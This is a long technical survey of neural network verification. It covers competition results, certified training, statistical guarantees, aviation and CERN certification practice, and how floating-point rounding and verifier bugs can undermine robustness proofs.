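The taxiing set uses the combined generator and controller from Katz, Corso and colleagues. In each of the 60 problems, a tool must check whether the network stays close to a simpler linear model in one part of its input range. Six of the seven tools solved them all, so the generator turns an image problem into one of the easiest in the competition.

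All 124 main-track problems that α,β-CROWN failed to solve involved images. The number of parameters is a poor predictor of difficulty. The small transformers were much harder to verify than the larger VGGNet-16, some of whose problems involve changing only a single pixel.

In July 2026, α,β-CROWN won again. Ladner and colleagues report that it scored 94% on the main track, compared with 95% in 2025, but the problem sets had changed, so this doesn't show a decline. On the AC power flow set, which had 69 problems in both years, it solved 68, up from 63. The number of tools that solved all 12 problems about safety certificates for controllers rose from one in 2025 to three in 2026.

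### How the choice of problems affects the scores

Participants vote on which sets enter the main track, which favours networks that many tools can already handle. In 2025, the transformers and VGGNet-16 were in the extended track. The sentence set, whose networks have only 4,000 parameters, supplied 1,080 of the 2,699 main-track problems. Without it, α,β-CROWN's success rate falls from 95% to 92%.

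Other choices make the problems harder. For CIFAR-100, the designers removed every image that basic CROWN could verify, so the 64.5% covers only the harder images. For the transformers, they removed the images that were easy to verify and most of those for which an attack found a counterexample. The success rate over all images would be higher in both cases.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed at least seven of the 25 sets in 2025, one of them with collaborators. This is not necessarily unfair, since the other tools' teams could vote on the sets and the α,β-CROWN team has good reason to publish problems it finds difficult. But the designers trained the CIFAR-100 networks with CROWN's bounds, so those networks probably suit this kind of verifier better than an ordinary network would.

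Developers also have about seven weeks to tune their verifiers to new problem sets. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set 8 May as the deadline for those sets and 30 June for the final versions of the tools. An engineer with an unusual network would not have a team of specialists to do this tuning.

A problem counts as "solved" whether the verifier proves the property or finds a counterexample. In the CORA set, α,β-CROWN solved 153 problems, but 131 of the answers showed that the network was not robust. A high success rate means that the verifier usually reaches an answer, but an aircraft manufacturer also needs that answer to be a proof that the property holds.

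### Training networks that are easier to prove

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by putting the verifier's bounds into the training objective. With interval bounds, training reduces the largest error that the bounds allow anywhere in a small box around each example, whereas ordinary training reduces the error on the example itself. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed that this works well even though interval bounds are very loose on ordinary networks.

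The two-neuron network has an interval bound of 4 but a true maximum of 2, because x2 raises one unit and lowers the other. If training removed x2 from both units, the network would become 2·ReLU(x1) and the interval bound would be exactly 2, but the network would lose any information that x2 carried.

In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2023) reduced the loss by training on smaller boxes inside the permitted one. On CIFAR-10, their network classified 79.2% of unaltered images correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness to changes of up to 2/255 per colour value for 62.8%. At 8/255, the figures were 52.4% and 35.1%. The best adversarially trained model on the RobustBench leaderboard classifies more images correctly under attack at 8/255 than this network does without an attack, but it has no proof of robustness.

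The transformers in the 2025 competition have a similar weakness. They classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, although their small size must explain some of the errors.

Lower accuracy is itself a safety problem for an aircraft. Making a network reliably resist tiny pixel changes would not be worthwhile if it then misread many more ordinary runway images. Certified training makes more sense for tasks with few inputs, where the bounds are tighter and the network loses less accuracy.

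### Guarantees from statistics

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times, run the network on each noisy copy, and take the most common answer as the decision. If that answer comes up with probability p, which must be above one half, no change with a straight-line length below

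radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the decision. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 0.58.

The method works for a network of any size or design. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as both correct and robust within a radius of 0.5. p has to be estimated from samples, and they used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to keep the chance of a false certificate to at most 1 in 1,000. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, so the aircraft would have to run the network many times for every camera frame, though fewer than 100,000.

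Conformal prediction gives a different kind of statistical guarantee. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies it to networks that draw a box around the runway. Engineers run the detector on set-aside images, measure how much each box would have to grow to contain the whole runway, and choose a margin that is enough for, say, 95% of the images. The same margin should be enough for about 95% of new images from the same source.

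This deals directly with the errors a detector makes on ordinary images. However, the 95% is an average, so a detector that worked perfectly in clear weather but failed on every image with strong glare could still meet it if glare was rare enough in the images set aside.

### Do pixel changes miss the failures that matter?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most work on small pixel changes did not address a real security problem. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign has no reason to keep the change invisible, and can cover the sign or knock it over, as wind can also do. They also pointed out that if a network makes mistakes on ordinary images, an attacker can look for those mistakes instead of changing pixels.

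Someone who could alter the pixels inside an aircraft's camera system could probably replace the whole image. Fog, glare and an unfamiliar runway are more likely than tampering to cause a failure, and they change the image far more than a typical proof covers. Brightening an image by a tenth of the full scale changes each pixel by about 25/255, three times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

Later experiments showed that robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training made networks more robust to noise but less robust to fog and changes in contrast. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to artificial changes was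 a poor predictor of robustness to natural differences between data sets.

One reply is that withstanding small pixel changes is a minimum requirement. Every camera produces some noise, and a network whose answer flips under tiny changes is hard to trust in fog. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, a 2019 paper that Gilmer himself co-wrote with Ford and others, linked the two problems because a network that makes errors on noisy images will also make errors on images very close to the clean ones. This supports checking small pixel changes, but it doesn't make that check sufficient.

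A stronger reply is that verifiers can handle other changes if somebody writes them down. A simple model of fog blends each pixel x with a grey value g:

foggy pixel = (1 − t)·x + t·g

For a given photograph, x and g are fixed, so the result is linear in t. An engineer can add this formula as an extra layer in front of the network and have the verifier check every t from 0 to 0.5. Thousands of pixels then depend on a single input, which makes the problem much easier than verifying a box in which each pixel varies separately. Preprocessing can also remove some changes. The taxiing system shifts every image to the same average brightness, which largely removes a uniform brightening before the image reaches the network.

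Real fog is thicker in the distance and blurs edges, so the formula models it only partly. A generator can learn more complicated effects from data. Kaulen and colleagues describe a problem set that joins a digit classifier to a generator trained to reproduce a particular distortion, and α,β-CROWN solved all 72 problems in the set. But a generator learns only the conditions in its training images. The one for taxiing was trained on images from 200 metres of a single simulated runway, so the proof doesn't extend to another airport.

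Closed-loop proofs offer some protection against occasional errors, because a controller that misreads one frame can correct itself on the next. This helps less with glare or fog, which can push the estimate in the same direction for many frames. The taxiing proof covers repeated errors, since it allows for the worst steering angle at every step, but again only for images that the generator can produce.

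On balance, Gilmer and colleagues are right to object to pixel boxes as the main evidence for a runway network. Generators and camera-movement formulas represent the real risks better, and progress with them depends as much on data as on faster verifiers. *LARD 2.0* notes that earlier landing studies typically used private data or a single simulator, and rarely described in detail the conditions their system was meant for. Without that description, nobody can tell whether a generator covers the right images.

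A landing system can also check for images it should not rely on. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes earlier checks that test whether the detected points fit the geometry of a runway, and proposes also monitoring the network's internal features. If the monitor raises an alarm, the pilots can fall back on radio guidance or GPS. The paper also reports that assurance for a neural network often amounts to testing it on images held back from training.

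## Aircraft maintenance predictions and what certifiers accept

Airlines replace many aircraft parts on a fixed schedule, whether or not the parts are worn out. Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, has built convolutional ReLU networks that estimate from sensor data how much longer a part will last, so that mechanics can replace it only when necessary. The company then joined the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in a project called ForMuLA, which examined how formal proofs about such a network could support an approval. Few verification studies involve a regulator, so this one gives better evidence than most about what certifiers might accept.

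### Three kinds of property

The networks estimate remaining useful life, the time a component such as a bearing or pump has left. Overestimating it leaves a worn part on the aircraft, while underestimating it wastes a good part. In its summary of ForMuLA, EASA describes a network that provides these estimates for mechanical bearings to maintenance staff on the ground. Kaulen and colleagues add that such a network could inform pilots during a flight, when they would have less time than maintenance staff to question a wrong estimate.

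Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, published the estimator as a test for verifiers, and the yearly competition uses it. The problem set has three networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs, which are mainly readings from several sensors at successive time steps. The specifications are of three kinds:

| Property | Requirement | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | errors in a few readings change the estimate only slightly | 2 to 16 readings, each changed by 5% to 40% |
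| Monotonicity | shifting readings in one direction never moves the estimate the wrong way | shifts of 5% to 20% |
| If-then | readings within stated ranges give an estimate within a stated range | several ranges of different widths |

Stability is local robustness for a network that outputs a number instead of a decision. Almost any change in the readings moves the number a little, so the specification has to include a tolerance. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, gives a formula for surrogate models, which are networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations. Let l and u be the lowest and highest outputs that an engineer will accept near an input X. For a network f with one output, the property holds if

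max(f(Z) − u, l − f(Z)) ≤ 0

for every input Z within, say, 5% of X. The first difference is positive when the output is too high, and the second when it is too low.

Suppose the two-neuron network predicts remaining life in thousands of hours, and the engineer accepts a change of up to 0.1 in either direction. At (0.8, 0.2) the prediction is 1.6, so l is 1.5 and u is 1.7. If each reading can be off by up to 5%, both units stay on and the output, 2·x1, lies between 1.52 and 1.68. The left side of the formula is then at most −0.02, so the property holds. With errors of up to 10%, the output can reach 1.76, which exceeds u by 0.06, so the property fails.

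A proof that expresses sensor error as a percentage of the reading allows for almost no error when the reading is near zero. An engineer can avoid this by using a percentage of the sensor's full range instead.

In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN solved every problem in the Collins set. However, the stability problems allow at most 16 of 400 or more inputs to change. A sensor that has drifted out of calibration gives wrong readings at every time step, so if the input covered 30 time steps, it would alter 30 readings, nearly twice as many as any of these problems allows.

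### Proofs at test points

Ideally, monotonicity would hold for every possible input. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) replaces such global properties with many local ones, each covering the neighbourhood of one point in the test data. The method first uses abstract interpretation, which can prove a property by pushing bounds through the network, much as interval bound propagation does. It then uses simulation to search for counterexamples.

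A network can pass at every test point and still violate the global property. In the two-neuron network, let x2 measure wear, so that the predicted life y must never rise as x2 rises. Take three test points with x1 = 0.5 and raise the wear by 0.2 at each:

| Wear x2 | Prediction y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 to −0.4 | falls from 1.1 to 1.0 | pass |
| −0.2 to 0 | stays at 1.0 | pass |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | stays at 1.0 | pass |

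Between 0.5 and 0.7, however, the prediction rises from 1.0 to 1.2, so the network predicts a longer remaining life for a badly worn part than for a moderately worn one. The check missed this because the test data contained no badly worn parts. An airline's records could easily have the same gap, because airlines replace parts early and few wear out in service.

Kirov and colleagues leave it to future work to collect evidence that the local properties are an adequate substitute and to calculate how much those properties could miss.

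The if-then properties avoid the problem because each covers a whole region, as the collision avoidance properties do. An example is "if x1 is between 0.6 and 0.8 and x2 is between −0.2 and 0.2, then y is between 1.2 and 1.6." Properties with wider input ranges cover more situations but are harder to prove. EASA lists the scalability of the tools as the project's main unsolved difficulty.

### Where a proof fits in an approval file

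Engineers seeking approval for ordinary flight software are expected to trace the code to written requirements and to run tests that exercise all of it. They cannot trace a neural network's weights to requirements in this way. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from Collins, points out that neural networks also reach full test coverage too easily. The program performs the same multiplications for every input, so one test can run nearly all of the code and reveal very little about what the network does with other inputs.

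SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have a joint committee working on a replacement for these checks. Cofer outlines its draft process in four stages:

1. Define the conditions in which the system will operate, collect data that represent them, and train the network.
2. Verify the trained network's generalization, stability and robustness.
3. Turn the network into flight software using traditional methods.
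4. Check that this software, on its actual hardware, keeps the properties of the trained network.

Proofs about the network mainly belong in the second stage, where the draft's terms differ from those in most verification research. In the draft, stability concerns small disturbances around training examples, robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the operating conditions, and generalization concerns inputs between the training examples. A proof of local robustness would therefore count as evidence of stability, and the manufacturer would still have to show how the network behaves near the edge of the operating conditions.

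| What the file has to show | What a formal proof can contribute |
|---|---|
| Small sensor errors have small effects | a proof around each chosen input |
| Outputs are sensible at the edge of the operating conditions | a proof, if numerical ranges can describe the edge |
| Errors stay small between training examples | a proof, for networks with few inputs |
| The network has no unintended behaviour | proofs that rule out particular faults |
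| The data represent real operation | nothing directly |
| The requirements are complete and correct | sometimes a counterexample that exposes a bad rule |
| The whole system is safe | evidence about one component |

"No unintended behaviour" is the hardest requirement to meet with proofs, because each proof rules out only a fault that somebody thought of. Cofer describes an analysis of a Boeing collision avoidance network with the verifier Marabou. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction and less than 2,750 metres away. It also showed that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The analysts found this fault because they had written a property for that situation.

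Showing that data are adequate takes different evidence from showing that a network has certain properties. In ForMuLA, Collins used statistical methods to assess data quality and formal methods to check the network's properties. According to EASA, its later research project MLEAP also treated data representativeness, model generalization and model robustness as separate technical questions. The separation makes sense for the bearing network. If all its training data came from aircraft in mild climates, it could satisfy every property in the problem set and still overestimate the life of a bearing on a desert route.

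Some hazards lie outside the network. A mechanic might connect a sensor to the wrong bearing, or an airline might keep using an estimate after fitting a new type of pump. The prediction would then be for the wrong part, and a proof about the network's weights would not reveal the mistake.

### Bounding the error itself

For a network with few inputs, engineers can attempt a much stronger proof. Clavière (2025), in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, presents a method from Collins that proves a limit on the network's error everywhere in its input range. The method works as follows:

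1. Divide the input range into regions.
2. For each region, state that the network's error stays below a chosen threshold at every point.
3. Try to prove this with a verifier.
4. Where the proof fails, sample or generate more data, divide the region further and try again.

A proof of this kind requires some knowledge of the right answer between the data points. Suppose an engineer knows that the correct output in one region lies between 1.2 and 1.4, and a verifier proves that the network's output there lies between 1.15 and 1.45. The error is then at most 0.25. If the threshold is 0.1, the engineer has to divide the region into smaller ones, where both ranges are narrower and the limit on the error is therefore lower.

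Clavière reports verifying an avionics network in this way. For such a network, the result comes close to ruling out unintended behaviour, because any large mistake would exceed the limit on the error. It is also a firmer guarantee than the usual statistical estimate of generalization, which holds only with a certain level of confidence.

The method would not work for the bearing network, which has 400 inputs. Dividing each input into ten parts would give 10^400 regions, compared with 100,000 for a network with five inputs. Nobody knows the correct remaining life for every combination of sensor readings either, so there is no complete reference to compare the network with, as there is for one that copies a lookup table or a physical formula.

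### Which networks could come first

Aviation authorities grade software by the harm its failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Cofer suggests starting with two groups of networks. For level D, where a failure has only minor effects, the applicant could test the network as a black box against its requirements and supply some added information about the training data and operating conditions. Networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs could be used at levels up to A after a full assurance process, including a justification that the network has no unintended behaviour.

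The bearing estimator has too many inputs for the second group, so its best chance under this scheme would be a use in which failures have minor effects. A maintenance tool might qualify if mechanics also inspect the parts. It would be harder to justify if the airline cancelled inspections because of the estimates, but much of the saving would come from cancelling them.

Cofer also points out that collision avoidance does not strictly need a neural network. Neural networks are most useful for interpreting images, where they are also hardest to verify. The networks most likely to be fully verified are therefore often the ones manufacturers need least. This weakens the argument that better verifiers will bring many more ReLU networks into aircraft, at least until verifiers can handle realistic images.

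### Aviation rules in October 2026

EASA does not yet have final rules for AI. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements, including the one on robustness, would therefore apply to aircraft through aviation law.

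EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation covers AI that assists people or works with them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) gave the consultation period as three months, and comments eventually closed in March 2026. EASA had still not published its responses by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also extended its guidance to advanced automation, including systems that operate without a person present.

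EASA allows and has encouraged formal methods but does not require them. The ForMuLA report links them to several of EASA's certification objectives but does not recommend any particular method or tool. On its MLEAP page, EASA calls them an efficient means of meeting certification objectives. A manufacturer can thus expect EASA to take a good proof seriously, but can offer other evidence instead.

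The SAE and EUROCAE process standard is numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Cofer's presentation called the draft AS6983, but Ducoffe was using the newer number by November 2024. ARP stands for "aerospace recommended practice", so the document would normally bind a manufacturer only if an authority or a contract adopted it. Cofer suggests that an applicant could justify the absence of unintended behaviour with any of formal methods, traditional mathematical reasoning, or extremely dense training and test data. His proposal is based on a 2023 draft, and the final standard may differ.

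In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) favours an incremental approach, starting with lower-risk uses to gain experience. It distinguishes networks whose weights stay fixed after training from systems that keep learning in service. The roadmap is not legally binding, so it does not require formal methods. Manufacturers must agree with the FAA on the evidence for each project, and that evidence may include a proof.

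NASA (2024) also identified kinds of evidence for assuring learned components in aircraft. NASA does not approve aircraft, so its list is research for the authorities and manufacturers.

Both authorities already accept formal proofs about ordinary software. A 2011 supplement to the main software standard explains how applicants can use proofs in place of some tests, and Airbus did this for part of the software on the A380. Neural networks are harder to certify this way because engineers can rarely write down everything the network should do, so the proofs cover a much smaller share of the requirements.

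### Process plants and CERN

Refineries, chemical plants and other process industries follow IEC 61511, a standard for safety instrumented systems, which protect a plant when something goes wrong, for instance by shutting it down. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego et al., 2025) notes that the current version does not consider neural networks for this purpose. The standard therefore has no provision for proofs about a network or for any other evidence specific to networks.

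This matters less if the network only runs the plant and a separate system protects it. Fink and colleagues give the example of a temperature that should settle around 30°C and must never exceed 60°C. A network could aim for 30°C while a simple conventional switch shuts the equipment down well before 60°C. The switch would provide the safety function, and proofs about the network would mainly help avoid unnecessary shutdowns.

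CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is exploring neural networks for several control tasks. One network regulates a cooling tower for the Large Hadron Collider, and others steer particle beams, align equipment that cleans the beam, and correct the readings of radiation monitors. Researchers have verified properties of the cooling tower network, taken first steps toward verifying the radiation monitor network, and are studying the robustness of the alignment network.

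For one of the cooling tower properties, the engineers wanted to know whether the network could ever choose a fan speed in a certain range. A verifier normally proves claims about all inputs, so they gave it the opposite claim, that the fan speed is always outside the range. Any counterexample is then an input that produces a speed in the range. In the two-neuron network, an engineer can show that outputs between 0.9 and 1.1 are possible by asking the verifier to prove that y never falls in that range. The engineer wants the verdict "broken", which the verifier would return with a counterexample such as (0.5, 0), where y is 1.

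Writing the properties often takes several attempts because the people involved have different training. Fink and colleagues describe a workflow from the newer standards in which three specialists take part:

1. A safety engineer identifies a hazard, such as overheating.
2. A control engineer turns it into a concrete limit on temperature.
3. A formal methods expert writes the limit in a form that a verifier can read.

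If the result does not match the original concern, they revise it. CERN hopes eventually to have tools that safety and control engineers can use directly, which would remove one source of misunderstanding.

Closed-loop proofs are also difficult. Fink and colleagues rate methods that follow a system through several steps as less scalable than open-loop methods that compute bounds, and general software model checkers as the least scalable of the three. For temperature control, they consider certificates like those described for aircraft promising, though valid certificates are still hard to construct for large networks.

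### Standards that recommend formal methods

Fink and colleagues report that three newer documents on machine learning in safety-critical systems recommend formal methods for high-risk systems: ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC TR 5469 on functional safety and AI, and ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles. The aviation rules give formal methods weaker support, since they treat proofs as only one way to comply.

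The recommendations have limited legal force. ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them. TR 5469 is a technical report, which provides information and sets no requirements. A PAS is a provisional specification that ISO can publish before full agreement on a standard.

The second part of ISO/IEC 24029 gives the most detail on verification. ISO/IEC (2023) organize it around four properties:

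| Property | Roughly what an engineer would ask |
|---|---|
| Stability | Does the output stay the same, or nearly so, throughout a stated set of inputs? |
| Sensitivity | How much can the output change when the inputs change? |
| Relevance | How much does each input affect the output? |
| Reachability | Can the system reach a certain state as it operates? |

The document also covers solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking as ways to check such properties. This gives manufacturers and assessors a shared vocabulary, which could prevent confusion when aviation engineers and verification researchers mean different things by "robustness".

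### Has a proof helped any network gain approval?

EASA's summary of ForMuLA, the Collins presentations from 2023 and 2025, and CERN's review of its own projects contain no example of a network that a regulator has approved for operational use partly because of a formal proof. The trade press reports from AVweb and CAPA, an aviation research firm, contain none either. An example may still exist, because these sources cover only a small part of the world's approvals and manufacturers rarely publish their approval files.

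The bearing network was a demonstration, and CERN was still planning its first steps in applying the newer safety standards to its networks. Another EASA project produced a likelier candidate for approval. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said that an AI-based system for detecting other aircraft could be certified early in 2026. He mentioned continuous safety assessment after the system enters service, but CAPA's account does not mention a formal proof. Approval would show that a learned component can pass certification, but not that it passed because of verification.

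Another way to gain approval relies less on proofs about the network. In a collision avoidance demonstration that Cofer describes, a neural network proposes one route and a conventional backup planner proposes another. A monitor predicts where each route would take the aircraft and where the intruder will go, then selects a route. The tests included a deliberately defective network. To get this design approved, engineers would mainly have to show that the monitor and the backup planner work, which they can do with established methods. A proof about the network could still show that the backup would rarely be needed.

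## When a proof does not cover the program that runs

A verifier proves statements about a mathematical function, but an aircraft or a bank runs a program that only approximates this function. Researchers have found programs that violate a property that a verifier had reported as proved. In some cases the property did hold for the function, and rounding in the program caused the violation. In others the verifier had a bug.

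### How rounding changes an answer

A computer stores most numbers with a fixed number of digits and rounds the result of every operation to fit. The two-neuron network accepts if y is at least 1. At the input (0.0996, 0.9), only the first unit is on, so y = x1 + x2 = 0.9996 and the network should reject. A computer that keeps three significant digits would round 0.9996 to 1.00 and accept. A verifier that works with exact numbers could correctly prove that the network rejects this input, and the program would still accept it.

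The order of additions matters too. On the same computer, computing 100 + 0.4 − 100 from left to right gives 0, because 100.4 rounds to 100. Computing 100 − 100 + 0.4 gives 0.4.

Real computers keep about seven significant digits in 32-bit format and about sixteen in 64-bit format, but the same thing happens. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which can come out as 0 in 64-bit arithmetic, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes out as 1. A unit in a trained network may add hundreds of terms, and the programmer usually leaves their order to a software library. The library may split the sum among many processor cores, so the order can depend on the hardware and on how many inputs the program handles at once, and can even vary from run to run.

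Rounding can also break monotonicity. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), which never falls as x rises, although its 32-bit version sometimes does. The glucose network with restricted weights does not have this problem if the program always adds the same terms in the same order. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so more insulin still cannot raise the prediction.

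### Robustness claims that failed

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses a mixed-integer solver. They trained small convolutional ReLU networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, and started from 32 images in each set for which MIPVerify had proved robustness. They ran the networks with five methods of computing a convolution, all of which would give the same result in exact arithmetic, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an input within the permitted distance of the original image that changed the program's output class, despite MIPVerify's proof.

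| How the program computed convolutions | Digits: failures out of 32 | CIFAR-10: failures out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is a faster shortcut with larger rounding errors, and it failed in half of its 64 cases.

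Jia and Rinard looked for claims that were only just true, so the overall share, 26%, is not the failure rate for ordinary images. Rounding would rarely matter for an image with a comfortable margin. But robustness proofs are supposed to hold against an opponent who chooses the worst input, and such an opponent would look for the same borderline cases.

CROWN, a less precise verifier that computes linear bounds without a search, did better. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the borderline ones, so its loose bounds left a safety margin. That margin was not enough when Jia and Rinard could choose the network as well as the input. CROWN declared their network robust, but they found inputs that broke the claim with all five methods.

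Szász and colleagues designed networks that behave differently in different computing environments. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly when a graphics processor handled ten at a time, and 0.11% when it handled them one by one. They also tested eight verifiers, in ten set-ups, on altered versions of one digit classifier. A verifier that covered every environment would not have certified any of these networks as robust.

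| What triggers the fault | Set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|
| Number of digits (32-bit or 64-bit) | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest test | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder test | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest test | 10 of 10 |

One objection to the hardest test is that the fault never appeared in any of the eight environments Szász and colleagues tried. They reply that it is hard to list every order in which a complex system might do its calculations, so a verifier should allow for all of them.

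An honest manufacturer is very unlikely to produce such a network by accident. The result matters more to a bank that buys a network from a supplier, or to an authority that assesses another organization's network, because a supplier could hide a fault that the verifier would miss.

### Why sound bounds can miss the program's output

Many verifiers account for their own rounding by rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up. The exact answer then always lies between the bounds, but the answer the program computes may fall outside them.

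Suppose a verifier on the three-digit computer bounds the sum of 100, 0.4 and −100. If it first subtracts 100 from 100, both of its bounds are 0.4, which is the exact answer. A program that adds from left to right outputs 0, which is outside those bounds. If the verifier also adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 for the lower bound and up to 101 for the upper bound. Subtracting 100 then gives bounds of 0 and 1, which contain both the exact answer and the program's output.

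Szász and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Bounds computed in the program's own order and number format are reliable for the program. When the program may use any order, bounds from a single order can miss its output. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because it would give 0.4 again. The verifier would have to find the orders that give the lowest and highest outputs. Szász and colleagues show that sorting the numbers by size does not always find the lowest output, and they suspect the problem is NP-hard.

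### The cost of covering rounding errors

Engineers can leave a safety margin for rounding error. In the two-neuron network, the radius at (0.8, 0) is 0.3, because the lowest output within distance r is 1.6 − 2r and the output must be at least 1. If rounding can change y by at most 0.01, the engineer can require 1.01 instead, which lowers the radius to 0.295. The reduction is small, but the engineer needs a reason to believe the figure of 0.01. Jia and Rinard warn against guessing a margin, for example by proving robustness for a distance of 0.1 and claiming it for 0.09999. The rounding error can be much larger in some networks, and a dishonest supplier can scale a network to enlarge it.

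A verifier can calculate the margin by following the program operation by operation and bounding each rounding error. Jia and Rinard consider this more practical than exact arithmetic, which would be slow and would require a program that runs the network exactly. They knew of no deep learning library that offers one. But the proof then covers only one implementation, so engineers have to redo the analysis if they switch to the Winograd method or to a chip that keeps fewer digits. They may also have to give up some speed to keep the order of additions fixed. These restrictions seem more acceptable for flight software, where engineers settle the hardware and code before approval, than for a bank's servers.

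Some verifiers already account for part of the difference between the proof and the program that runs. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness when the tool runs on a CPU. For the 2026 competition, the developers chose a machine that also had a GPU, for which they make no such claim.

Networks whose scores are guaranteed not to change faster than a set limit need a similar correction. On the three-digit computer, with x2 at 0.9, raising x1 from 0.0994 to 0.0996 raises the computed y from 0.999 to 1.00. The output changes five times as much as the input, although the exact slope there is 1. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem.

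Engineers can also apply general software verifiers to the network's code, so that a proof would cover the program as written. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests how well these verifiers work on such code and notes that earlier attempts had mixed results.

Another option is to change the network so that rounding errors cannot build up. Quantised networks use a limited set of values, often whole numbers or fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of decimal places. Sums of whole numbers are exact as long as they stay within the computer's range, so the order of addition does not affect the result. Jia and Rinard point out that this can work even on ordinary hardware. If every correct result is a multiple of 0.01 and the error is always below 0.005, the correct result for a computed value of 0.997 must be 1.00, and the program can round it to that.

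Quantising a network can lower its accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues list three networks for reading traffic signs in which nearly all the weights are +1 or −1. Two of them keep a small number of ordinary parameters and recognised 96.45% and 95.28% of German signs. The third has only binary parameters and recognised 81.54%. Its input images were also smaller, which probably explains part of the gap. Verifiers also need methods suited to the rounding steps, and Jia and Rinard found less research on training and verifying quantised networks than ordinary ones.

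### Bugs in the verifiers

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested verifiers on 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find. A verifier that reports "proved" on any of these problems is wrong.

| Verifier | False proofs | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 when splitting units, 7 when splitting inputs | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 when splitting units, 4 when splitting inputs | average pooling |
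| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh units, transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

The last two gave no false proofs, but they were tested on fewer problems because they could not read the transformers. None of the verifiers gave a false proof for the fully connected ReLU networks or the convolutional ones without pooling.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Average pooling replaces each patch of an image with its average, and neighbouring patches can overlap. Both tools used a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that patches never overlap and silently calculated wrong bounds when they did. The library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how it worked with an outside solver, but the exact cause remained unknown.

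Comparing tools with each other can miss a bug they share. An engineer who ran both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on a network with average pooling might have taken their agreement as strong evidence, even though both verdicts depended on the same faulty code. Checking a verdict against a known answer avoids this problem.

### Wrong verdicts in the competition

The yearly competition includes a version of SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, the set of 3-SAT puzzles with known answers. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 puzzles. PyRAT, nnenum and NNV left many unsolved but gave no wrong answers. SobolBox, which samples the network and proves nothing, gave 33 wrong answers. Every SoundnessBench problem that year had a counterexample, and developers could read this in the problem description. This version is therefore a weaker test than the original, which also includes problems without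 planted counterexamples so that developers cannot know the right answer in advance.

The organisers rely on counterexamples to expose false proofs. In 2025 they found that some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another because of rounding. They therefore counted wrong results in two ways, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth. The counts include cases where a tool claimed a counterexample but did not supply one.

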